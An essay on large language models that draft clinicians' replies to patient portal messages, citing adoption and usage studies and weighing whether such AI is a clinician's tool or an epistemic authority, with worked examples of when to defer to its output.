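# Epistemic Authority and Human Oversight of AI in Clinical Communication

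## How AI takes part in messages between patients and clinicians

Much of the contact between patients and clinicians now happens in writing. Patients send questions through a patient portal, a secure website or app that also shows them their records. In 2024, 92% of US hospitals offered such messaging, according to federal figures cited in *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain* (Becker's Hospital Review). Since 2023, many hospitals have drafted clinicians' replies with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Other LLM tools write up consultations, question patients before a visit, or answer health questions with no clinician involved. Philosophers and clinicians disagree about whether such a tool can be an authority on clinical matters in its own right or is only an instrument of the clinician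 who uses it.

### One message, step by step

In a hypothetical example of an ordinary patient question, a 61-year-old man started taking lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, three weeks ago. On a Sunday evening, he writes in the patient portal that he has had a dry cough for a week and that it wakes him at night. He asks whether to stop the tablets. Lisinopril is a well-known cause of dry cough, but a cold can also cause one.

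His message most likely arrives in software from Epic, whose electronic health record holds 43.7% of the US acute-care market, according to *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026). AI drafts are replies that an LLM writes for a clinician to send, edit or discard. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that hospitals have run their live trials of these drafts mainly inside Epic's inbox.

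*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what the software does with a message. The study covered 100 physicians at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, who used Epic's drafting tool for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which combined fixed instructions, the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, the medication list and future appointments. GPT-4 then wrote the draft. The hospital ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from its word choice, so the same prompt gives nearly the same draft each time.

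For the man with the cough, the draft might thank him for writing, explain that lisinopril can cause a dry cough, ask him not to stop the tablets before his doctor replies, and tell him to seek emergency care if his lips swell or he has trouble breathing. This may all be sound, but the model had only the information in the prompt. If the man told a nurse by phone last week that he had caught a cold, and her note was not included in the prompt, the draft will not take the cold into account.

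When a doctor opens a patient's message, an AI draft appears beside it, and she can start from the draft or from a blank reply. In Groningen, clinician review was mandatory, meaning the doctor had to read and approve the AI text before it reached the patient. She could not see the prompts, which were the same for all 14 specialties and were left out of the published paper because of the hospital's agreement with Epic. She could therefore check the draft against the patient's chart, but presumably could not tell which parts of the chart had been used to write it.

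The clinician may send the AI's draft largely unchanged, rewrite it or discard it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe one draft that was heavily rewritten. A patient with a recent norovirus infection was due to send in a stool sample, and the draft recommended waiting until three weeks had passed because the virus can remain in the stool for that long. The physician's reply began with sympathy about the stomach flu, changed the wait to four weeks, and explained what further tests might follow if the value was high.

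The patient sees only the final text, under the doctor's name. If the man's doctor changed little in the draft, he is taking as her judgement sentences that she mostly approved rather than wrote. Much of the dispute is about whether approving a text amounts to judging the case.

### How many messages, and how many drafts

Hospitals adopted these tools because of the volume of patient messages. Jane Long and colleagues at New York University analysed 140 million US patient records and found that patients wrote an average of 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153% (HealthDay, 2026). Among patients who wrote at least one message, the averages were 2.2 and 5.4 (HIT Consultant, 2026). Patients sent 1.34 billion messages over the whole period, and office visits have returned to between two and three per patient a year, according to NYU Langone Health, so the messages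 are in addition to visits. In Croatian family practices, the median number of email consultations also rose, from 42 in 2019 to 3,669 in 2025, according to *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices*.

Epic announced its pilot of AI drafts in April 2023, and many US health systems have since introduced the feature widely, according to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. National figures cover generative AI as a whole, not drafting alone. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of 2,174 surveyed hospitals used generative AI within the record system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. In 2026 the research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 health systems, and 75% of the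 systems had at least one AI application in use, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

Clinicians who have the tool do not always use its drafts. In Groningen, physicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but more than half of those replies kept less than a tenth of its wording. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept at least a tenth. Use varied widely by specialty: oncologists started from the draft 21% of the time and orthopaedic surgeons every time, though the surgeons sent only 27 replies.

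American figures are mostly lower. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians at NYU Langone chose "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of the cases where the software offered a draft, over ten months and more than 55,000 messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts, and that the software also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered. Rates ranged from 12% to about 36% in the live pilots covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In one of these pilots, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no change.

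It is unclear whether AI drafts save clinicians time. Physicians in Groningen spent a median of 153 seconds on replies that kept a fair part of the draft and 157 seconds on replies they wrote from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that patients at Columbia University's medical centre got answers 29.5% sooner when the clinician used the draft, but that overall response times rose by 8.6% after the tool was introduced. Both Columbia results could hold if clinicians use drafts mainly for messages that were easy to answer anyway, and spend time reading and rejecting the other drafts.

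Most of these usage rates come from tools of 2023 and 2024, and better drafts now exist. In a Mayo Clinic study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated three replies to each of 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written which. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality. Two systems that the clinic managed itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The raters thought about 70% of the in-house drafts needed no editing, against 28% of Epic's. In the in-house systems, a separate model first searched the hospital record and the radiotherapy database for relevant facts, which may explain why their drafts stayed complete on difficult messages while Epic's became less so. But the systems also differed in their prompts, so the comparison cannot isolate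 the cause. The clinicians also agreed only weakly on whether a reply was correct (weighted kappa 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Low usage rates and heavy editing at least show that clinicians are exercising judgement. If drafts come to need no visible editing, it will no longer be possible to tell from the edits whether a clinician reviewed a draft carefully.

### Four uses, by who reads the output first

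The first reader has the first chance to doubt the text, and the uses of LLMs in clinical communication differ on exactly this point.

Clinicians read AI drafts before patients do. This arrangement now extends beyond replies. At Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, Epic's assistant for clinicians, Art, drafts the notes that explain laboratory and imaging results to patients (Memorial Hermann, 2026).

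An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. The clinician reads the note first here too, but it then goes into the record, where later clinicians may rely on it. Scribes have spread faster than any other use. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals on Epic's system had one. Rollins School of Public Health's *New Study Finds Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted* puts the share at 62% of 2,784 hospitals, with DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor the most widely used. Microsoft has since replaced DAX Copilot with Dragon Copilot, and Ambience is another competitor, according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). Early in 2026 Epic released its own scribe, AI Charting, which also queues orders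 based on the conversation.

Patients answer an intake chatbot's questions before a visit, and the chatbot sends the clinician a summary. The clinician reads the summary first and may be the only person who does. In Epic's version, Ergo Visit, the patient-facing assistant Emmie gathers the patient's concerns in the portal, and Art helps turn them into a list of topics for the doctor. In August 2026 it was live at Ochsner Health in New Orleans and with five physicians elsewhere, so intake remains the least common of the four uses. In October, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that the company was looking at AI agents for routine care.

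The last use involves no clinician. The patient types a question and reads the answer, and nobody else needs to see either. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, Microsoft's Copilot Health and Amazon One Medical's assistant all work this way. So does Epic's Ask Emmie, which is built into the patient portal and uses the patient's own chart. Sutter Health in California was the first to turn on Ask Emmie, in March 2026. Epic's developers say that access to the chart makes the answers safer and more accurate, but TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) gives no measurements for this. By OpenAI's count, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question in any week, which would be about 200 million people worldwide. In the first three months of 2025, 42 million patients wrote to a clinician through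 Epic's portal. These figures are defined too differently to give a meaningful ratio, but use without a clinician is clearly not marginal.

The man with the cough could have asked such a chatbot his question on Sunday night and received much the same paragraph that his doctor found on Monday morning. But according to TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?*, 63.1% of 1,185 patients surveyed were willing to wait for a clinician to answer a medical question, such as one about a new symptom. For scheduling and refills, most preferred the faster AI reply.

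### Authority, permission and reliability

An epistemic authority is a person or source that others have reason to defer to on a subject because it is better placed to know about it. Someone is always an authority for particular people and on a particular subject. For example, a doctor is an authority for her patient on what lisinopril does, but she may not be one for a lung specialist. The patient is better placed than either of them to know how badly his cough disturbs his sleep.

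Legal authority, by contrast, is a licence to examine, prescribe and sign. A doctor in her first year may change the man's prescription even if the hospital's pharmacist knows far more about the drug. Regulators can also extend permissions to software. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) mentions a skin cancer detection system that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has approved and that can operate autonomously. The approval determines what a clinic may do, but it does not by itself settle whether a dermatologist who disagrees with the system's result should defer to it.

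Reliability, the rate at which a source is right, comes closer to epistemic authority, and the disagreement about AI is largely about how close. A good thermometer is reliable, and a parent who reads 39.2 degrees accepts the figure. But the parent can't learn from the thermometer what the fever means or whether to worry. Kerasidou and Kerasidou adopt an account by the philosopher Dylan Mirek Popowicz, in which being able to help with those further questions is what makes a doctor an authority. She has command of a method of inquiry, so she can tell a patient what counts as a good reason to believe something, what state the evidence is in, and how to find out more. Others reply that where a system predicts better than doctors do, its record is reason enough to defer to it.

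### Replacing one's reasons, or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what deference requires. Linda Zagzebski takes a strict view, known as pre-emption, in which recognising someone as an authority on a question means letting their judgement replace one's own reasons rather than adding it to them. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou report her view, one adopts the authority's belief and dismisses any contrary belief. On a milder view, the authority's judgement is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

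Suppose the doctor knows about the cold and puts the chance that lisinopril is causing the cough at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The draft names lisinopril as the cause, and suppose drafts of this kind do so three times as often when it is the cause as when it is not. If she treats the draft as evidence, she multiplies her odds by three to get 9 to 7, a probability of about 56%, and might suggest waiting a week to see whether the cough clears. If she treats the draft as a pre-emptive authority, she sets aside her own estimate, accepts the draft's conclusion, and changes the prescription.

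Pre-emption is more reasonable than this example suggests. If a source is right more often than I am when we disagree, I risk making the result worse each time I mix my own opinion back in. But this argument assumes that the source's judgment already reflects the reasons it replaces. In the example it doesn't, because the prompt never mentioned the cold. An LLM that works from selected parts of a chart may be better than the doctor at identifying what causes coughs in general, but still lack the information to explain this man's cough.

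Jennifer Lackey and Rico Hauswald, as Kerasidou and Kerasidou report, object more broadly that pre-emption is never justified, while several other philosophers accept that deferring to a better-informed source is sometimes reasonable. Popowicz thinks pre-emption is poorly suited to the clinic because the right treatment for a patient depends partly on what that patient values. The doctor's task is therefore to help the patient see what the good reasons are, not simply to replace his belief with hers.

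### The positions, and the facts they depend on

Kerasidou and Kerasidou defend the tool view, on which an LLM is a medical instrument like a stethoscope or a scanner, and authority stays with the clinician who uses it. The opposing view is that an AI system can itself be an authority on questions where tests have shown it to be better placed than the people who would otherwise answer, which gives clinicians and patients reason to defer to it. An intermediate view is that the AI is not an authority but its tested output still carries weight, so the clinician decides but owes a reason for departing from that output.

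Part of this disagreement is conceptual, and no experiment will end it. A good deal of it, however, rests on questions of fact:

- Can readers tell good answers from bad ones when both are equally fluent? This is a question about calibration, the match between how confident someone is in answers and how often those answers are right. Among the answers a well-calibrated reader feels 80% sure of, about 80% are correct. Deferring to a source is risky for anyone whose confidence follows the prose instead.
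- Does warm wording raise trust in an answer without making the answer any better?
- Do clinicians catch the errors that drafts contain? The tool view needs them to, and the threat is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without the scrutiny that would reveal its errors.
- When a scribe or an intake chatbot summarises what a patient said, does the clinician still learn what she needs to know? An expert who sees the case only through a summary has lost some of her better position.
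- What do patients assume about who wrote a message, and does learning of AI's part change how far they rely on it?
- After a harmful message, is there a person who understood the system well enough, and had enough time and control, to have prevented the harm?

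## The case that AI is a tool and the clinician is the authority

Three independent arguments support the view that an LLM is the clinician's tool. The first is about the method that gives medical opinions their weight, the second about whether AI systems understand anything, and the third about the kind of question patients ask.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou admit that the comparison with a stethoscope is inexact, so the view that AI is a tool needs some argument. A stethoscope carries a sound to the doctor's ear, and she interprets it. On an account they take from the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, an AI system works on the content itself, for example by taking in a list of symptoms and returning a diagnosis.

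### The argument from method

Evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on the best available research, ranks systematic reviews and randomised trials at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and a doctor's own judgement at the bottom, because personal experience is so prone to bias. In *Doctor Knows Best*, Popowicz (2021) asks why patients should then defer to doctors. Popowicz notes that if the reason were only that doctors know the research, they would hardly differ from software that compiles medical evidence, and that even the proponents of evidence-based medicine give doctors a larger role.

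Popowicz's own answer is that a doctor has authority over how to reason about a medical question. He illustrates this with a visit to a dermatologist about a spreading, scaly rash. He suspected that his new foam mattress was the cause, but dropped the idea when the dermatologist told him to forget about it. Popowicz therefore keeps a form of pre-emption, in which the patient lets the doctor's judgement about what counts as good evidence replace his own, but still weighs his own reasons when deciding what to do.

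The doctor has this power because she speaks for a practice. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, describes individual experts as mere conduits for it. He contrasts a trivia enthusiast, who has memorised many true facts about diseases, with a doctor who takes part in finding the answers. Kerasidou and Kerasidou add a claim about machine learning, the training of software on large amounts of data, and the full argument then runs:

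1. A person has authority on a medical question because she is competent in the practice that makes medical answers credible.
2. That practice forms hypotheses about causes, tests them and gives reasons for its conclusions.
3. Machine learning finds correlations without testing what causes what.
4. An AI system is therefore not competent in the practice, and doctors should treat its output as they treat the output of their other tools.

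Suppose a model trained on prescription records learns that when patients on lisinopril complain of a cough, doctors usually switch them to losartan, another blood pressure drug. The pattern may be accurate but reflect only doctors' habits. To find out whether stopping lisinopril cures the cough, researchers have to take some patients off it and compare them with patients who keep taking it.

Even the accuracy figures for AI often depend on medical judgment. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow. A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, requires these cells to make up at least 10% of the sample, but experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. If developers settle the labels by majority vote, the data no longer show that disagreement. A model that scores 94% on such labels agrees with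 the professional consensus 94% of the time, which doesn't mean it is right 94% of the time. Accuracy figures for drafted messages have a similar problem, because the Mayo Clinic's raters agreed only weakly on which replies were correct. The point has less force when a model predicts events, such as which patients will be back in hospital within a month, because its score doesn't depend on expert opinion.

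### Lithium

Psychiatrists have long prescribed lithium to stabilise mood without fully knowing why it works. The philosopher Alex John London, whose objection Kerasidou and Kerasidou report, thinks much of medicine is like this. In his view, doctors' recommendations can be as opaque as a model's output and rest just as much on association, so the ability to explain a result should matter less than the ability to produce it.

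Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that gaps in causal knowledge are no reason to stop looking for causes. Medicine surrounds the individual doctor's judgement with training, procedures and trials, and it tries to narrow gaps in explanation. They add, again following Alvarado, that it may be sensible in practice to accept something merely because it works, but that this gives no reason to think it true.

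I find this reply only partly convincing, because "cause" here can refer to whether a treatment works or to how it works. A randomised trial can show that lithium prevents relapses without showing how. Evidence-based medicine ranks such trials near the top and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom, so clinicians already accept that a treatment works when the trials are good enough. A hospital could run the same kind of trial on an AI system.

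But the lithium example does not establish that AI has authority over clinicians. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium relies on it without deferring to it, since prescribing a drug doesn't involve accepting its judgment about a patient. If she defers to anything, it is to the trials. A good trial of a diagnostic system would likewise justify using the system, but would leave open whether its diagnosis should override hers. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* similarly accepts that well-validated systems can be reliable but denies that reliability amounts to authority.

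The tool view fits how some clinicians expect to work. Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed obstetricians and midwives about AI that would help them interpret recordings of a baby's heartbeat during labour. The interviewees wanted the system to be reliable. If it was, they would take its output into account but still make the decisions themselves. They could be wrong, though, about how much weight the output deserves.

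### When the software gives reasons

Kerasidou and Kerasidou write about machine learning in general, but their description best fits predictive systems, which take in data and return a label or a risk. An LLM can also write a causal explanation, such as that lisinopril slows the breakdown of bradykinin, a substance that can irritate the airways, and that the cough usually clears some weeks after a patient stops the drug. The model learned correlations too, but from a literature that already contains the results of causal research. The contrast between correlation and cause therefore no longer separates the LLM's draft from a doctor's reply, at least in their wording.

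An LLM can recall facts, as Popowicz's trivia enthusiast does, but it can also take on the questions that he reserves for authorities. If a patient asks whether a new mattress could explain a rash, it can list what would count for and against the idea and suggest sleeping elsewhere for a week. A defender of the tool view could answer that the LLM is only the trivia enthusiast with a better memory, but that would leave out this second ability. Popowicz allows in a footnote that if AI systems could one day fill all the roles he gives to doctors, there might be little need to defer to a doctor. He cites work suggesting this is a long way off, and he worries that opaque systems would make it harder for doctors and patients to reason together.

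On his account, an authority needs the skills of the practice and enough of the evidence in the case at hand. Drafting tools still lack some of that evidence. The tool in Groningen, for example, had only part of the chart. Kerasidou and Kerasidou quote a related claim, that a model cannot check its output against any reality outside itself. That is less true of systems that search the patient's record before they write, as the Mayo Clinic's did. This gap in evidence will probably keep shrinking.

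However, access to the record does not make a system a member of the profession. Popowicz argues that a practice exists partly because its practitioners justify, criticise and police one another's conduct. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers whether AI that explains and criticises claims could belong to the scientific community, and answers that present systems stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them as members. *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?* similarly argues that ChatGPT can offer justifications and respond to challenges to some extent but has no institutional position of its own.

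The argument from method is stronger against LLMs in this form, but it has become an argument about professional standing. Professional standing matters for deciding who should answer to the patient. It matters less for judging whether the draft is correct, because the truth of a sentence about bradykinin doesn't depend on whether its source can lose a licence.

### The argument from agency

The second argument rests on what makes someone an expert, not on how medicine does its research. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the person who has it. They argue that no AI system is an expert, however accurate its predictions, because an expert must stand in a certain relation to understanding and show certain intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. As Kerasidou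 and Kerasidou summarise the argument, understanding means being able to recognise that something is true, appreciate why its truth matters and act on it.

The tool view needs one more premise, that only an expert can be an authority. Ferrario and colleagues do not fully accept this premise. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's bioethics institute, they allow AI a weak authority in certain contexts. They also think a clinician and a system working well together can form a single expert, an idea that belongs with the intermediate view.

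Whether AI systems lack understanding depends on what "understanding" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding*, a cognitive science review, that LLMs appear to have some understanding of language. If understanding a drug means being able to say what would happen if things were different, we can test a model by asking it about many unfamiliar cases. For example, we could ask whether the man's cough would go away if he switched from lisinopril to enalapril, a closely related drug. It probably wouldn't, because enalapril acts on bradykinin in the same way. But if understanding also requires caring whether the answer is true, no set of test questions can show whether a model understands, and a patient may wonder why he should mind whether it cares as long as its answers are right.

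Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, assume that AI systems cannot have knowledge, consciousness or moral agency. Yet they would call a system humble in a derivative sense if it reliably shows its uncertainty and avoids overclaiming, because they judge humility by behaviour. Someone who wants to credit AI with authority could argue that understanding should be judged by behaviour too. I don't see an easy reason to accept that standard for humility but not for understanding.

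The link between expertise and authority can also be disputed. Kerasidou and Kerasidou grant that a system's relation to the truth might not matter much if the aim is accurate prediction, which is one reason they prefer to argue from method. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that being an instrument need not rule out being an expert.

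The remaining argument is mostly about acting on the truth. Suppose the doctor tells the man on Monday that his tablets are causing his cough, and on Tuesday she finds the nurse's note about his cold. She can see that her message was wrong, understand why that matters to him, and phone him. A drafting tool does nothing more after producing its text unless somebody builds in a further check. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) also quotes a passage saying that most philosophers hold that present AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility. Both are good reasons to want a person responsible for the message, but neither shows that the doctor knows better than the software what is causing the cough.

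### The argument from the question asked

The man with the cough asked whether to stop taking lisinopril, not what it does. Popowicz thinks this is typical of patients' questions.

The argument built on this assumes that what a patient should do depends on both the medical facts and what he cares about. It also assumes that medical knowledge, whoever or whatever supplies it, gives nobody authority over what he cares about. An accurate prediction therefore does not fully settle what he should do, and he needs someone to help him weigh the facts against his priorities. The clinician's task is to provide that help, using the AI's output.

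The better choice can depend on the patient's values even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the odds that lisinopril is the cause are 9 to 7, as in the earlier example, and the doctor can change the drug now or wait a week. If lisinopril is the cause, waiting gives the man another week of bad sleep (call this burden W), and she then has to change the drug anyway. If a cold is the cause, waiting spares him an unnecessary change, with its new prescription and possible side effects (call this burden C). Changing now is better when 9 × W is greater than 7 × C, that is, when another bad week would bother him more than about four-fifths as much as the change would. At the same odds, a lorry driver who has to stay alert would probably want the change, while a man who once reacted badly to a new drug might prefer to wait.

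Popowicz limits the doctor's authority accordingly. The doctor may correct a patient who thinks a side effect is likely when the evidence shows it is rare, but if the patient says he could not live with that side effect, the doctor has to treat this as a fact about him.

This argument is the hardest of the three to answer with better accuracy figures, but it applies to doctors as much as to software. Popowicz accepts that doctors don't have complete authority over the final decision either. A doctor can guide the patient's reasoning, but nothing in the premises limits that role to humans. An LLM could ask the man whether he drives for a living and explain how his answer affects the choice. Whether clinicians do this better is an empirical question.

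In practice, clinicians often have little time for this role. Physicians in Groningen, for example, spent about two and a half minutes on a reply. Popowicz draws on the philosopher Jeremy Howick, who argues that the role would require doctors to spend more time with patients and to train in drawing out their values. *Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy* argues that doctors' expertise is likely to fall short in several ways, but that patients can do little except defer to it. Popowicz concedes that his account of the doctor's authority remains a distant ideal for people whom medicine has treated unjustly.

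Many portal questions also have little to do with the patient's values. The Groningen patient with norovirus mainly needed to know how many weeks to wait. For such questions, this argument gives no reason to prefer the doctor's answer to a well-tested system's. Starke and colleagues suggest that a system should mark a "scope boundary" wherever its advice also needs the patient's own experience. This would at least show the clinician where a draft has gone beyond the medical facts.

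### What this asks of a clinician who sends a draft

For Popowicz, an opinion gets its authority from the sound practice that produced it. Two doctors could send the man the same message, "Lisinopril is the likely cause of your cough." One has checked when he started the tablets, read the nurse's note about the cold and still thinks the drug is the likelier cause. The other has only read the software's draft and found it plausible. On the tool view, the second doctor's message has no more authority than the software's output, although the man cannot know this.

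The judgement in the message must therefore be the clinician's own. She should be able to say why she believes it and what would change her mind, and her main reason cannot be that it was in the draft. Some sentences need more checking than others. She can approve a greeting by reading it. She already knows that a patient on lisinopril whose lips swell needs emergency care, so she can approve that warning at a glance. For a claim about what is causing this man's cough, she has to go back to the chart, especially if the software does not show her which parts of it were used. A recommendation may also depend on something that only he can tell her.

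A hospital cannot consistently call the draft a mere tool and also expect doctors to approve it as fast as they can read it. Some of the time the draft saves in typing will go to checking the case. If the doctor has not formed a view about what caused the cough, she should not send a sentence that states a cause. She can delete it and ask the patient when the cough began and whether he has had a cold.

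## The case that AI can be an authority within tested limits

Asking a doctor to form her own view before she sends a draft makes sense only if her view is worth having. On some questions the software may be right more often than she is, and then changing its answer to match hers would make the message worse.

### The argument from reliability

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more about the field, reads scans more reliably and makes better predictions from them. By the same reasoning, if an AI system outperforms the specialist in all these respects, she should adjust her verdict to match its output. They call this an epistemic obligation, a duty about what to believe.

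The duty holds only if other things are equal. They may not be if, for example, a patient has a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis, or if medical judgement includes practical know-how that nobody can encode in software. Bjerring and Busch are writing mainly about future systems, which they assume will be more accurate than the best doctors and have more of the relevant information.

The argument does not require the system to understand medicine. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone who can help others solve problems they could not solve alone in a given field. Software could arguably meet that condition. But Goldman also describes expertise as a capacity to form true beliefs about new questions, which brings back the dispute over whether software believes anything.

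Rico Hauswald, who rejects pre-emption, has weighed the arguments for and against treating LLMs as artificial epistemic authorities. Mizrahi (2025) replies in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that LLMs cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or answer for what they produce. This makes accountability part of what authority means, whereas for Bjerring and Busch authority depends on who is more likely to be right.

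### What a disagreement shows

Suppose a clinician answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an AI answers it correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the rates gives four possible outcomes:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 72% | 18% |
| **AI wrong** | 8% | 2% |

The AI and the clinician disagree in 26% of cases. Only the AI is right in 18% of all cases and only the clinician in 8%, so the AI is right in 69% of disagreements. A clinician who knows nothing else about the case should therefore side with the AI. She would be right 80% of the time if she always kept her own answer and 85% of the time if she tossed a coin at each disagreement, both of which are worse than following the AI.

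Doctors' and models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both learn from much of the same literature. If both are wrong in 6% of cases instead of 2%, they disagree in only 18% of cases, and the AI is right in 14 of those 18, or 78%. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time, compared with 97% if their errors are independent. Shared errors thus strengthen the case for deferring to the AI in a dispute but make a second opinion less valuable.

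A clinician who disagrees with the AI can be more likely to be right if she has seen something the AI has not. If they read the same part of the chart and the AI says lisinopril is causing the man's cough but the doctor says it isn't, the odds are 9 to 4 that the AI is right. She then finds the nurse's note about his cold. If such notes are three times as common when the drug is not the cause, the odds become 9 to 12, and the chance that the AI is right falls to 43%. Any clue that favours her answer by more than 2.25 to 1 makes her more likely to be right than the AI. Her feeling of certainty counts as a clue only if she is right more often when she feels certain.

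A strict pre-emptionist would still say she should set the note aside. *Deference to AI* (2025) instead proposes a "total evidence" account, under which she should count it as evidence.

Bjerring and Busch mention a real case of this kind, a system for reading retinal scans that had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians had the patient history and notes they normally use. A reviewer suggested that the duty to defer might therefore vary with how much a clinician knows, and be stronger for a junior doctor than for an experienced one. Bjerring and Busch set this point aside because they assume that AI will have more information than even expert clinicians. Today's drafting tools often have less information than clinicians do, so clinicians do not yet have a general duty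 to defer to them.

Discussion would be the natural way to find out who has the missing information. Kerasidou and Kerasidou quote Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who think that the clinician and the algorithm may both count as experts of sorts, although they have trained differently and reason very differently. According to the review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, two equally experienced doctors who disagree learn to explain their reasoning and look for each other's blind spots, but it is unclear how much weight an algorithm's suggestion should carry. Accuracy figures can supply a starting weight, as in the calculation above, but they don't show whether the AI had the nurse's note.

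### How AI has compared with clinicians

Much of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors comes from written cases. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six of them. About half, chosen at random, could use an LLM as well as their usual resources, and the rest could not use an LLM. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had no LLM, though with a wide margin of error (2 to 30 points).

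The model in this trial is about three years old, so the result probably understates what current software can do with a written case. But someone who knew which facts mattered had already collected them, and finding those facts is a large part of the work in a consultation.

Google has compared its conversational systems, including the supervised system g-AMIE, with doctors in text consultations where actors played the patients, and graders generally preferred the systems. These studies are better evidence about conversation than written cases are, because the software had to ask its own questions. However, an actor has a script with a known diagnosis and will normally give the relevant fact when asked, while a real patient may have forgotten it or may not want to mention it.

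Doctronic, a company that offers AI consultations and passes patients on to doctors, released a study of real patients in July 2025. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and chose a matching treatment plan in 99%. Treatment plans can match much more often than diagnoses because different diagnoses often lead to the same advice. For example, a patient with a cold and a patient with mild flu may both be told to rest.

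This study can't show that the AI was better than the doctors, because it used their conclusions as the standard. If the AI made the right diagnosis and the doctor made the wrong one, the case counted against the AI. Doctronic also reviewed the cases itself. Finding out who was right would require following the patients to see what happened to them. The evidence is therefore strongest for written cases, where AI alone has beaten doctors, and weakest for real patients, where the available comparison mostly measures agreement with doctors.

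### Systems with permission to act first

Regulators have nevertheless let some systems act without a clinician's prior approval. Bjerring and Busch mention that the US Food and Drug Administration approved a device in 2018 that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a clinician interpreting the result. The skin cancer system that NICE approved in Britain can also operate autonomously. Both do one narrow task whose outcome later examination can check, and the argument from reliability applies best to such tasks.

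Utah has gone further, though so far more on paper than in practice. The state can waive some of its rules for companies that test AI services, and it has done so for Doctronic's prescription renewal system. A patient proves his identity and names a drug a doctor has already prescribed. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects and changes in his health, and recommends a renewal or refers him to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state has since dropped two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

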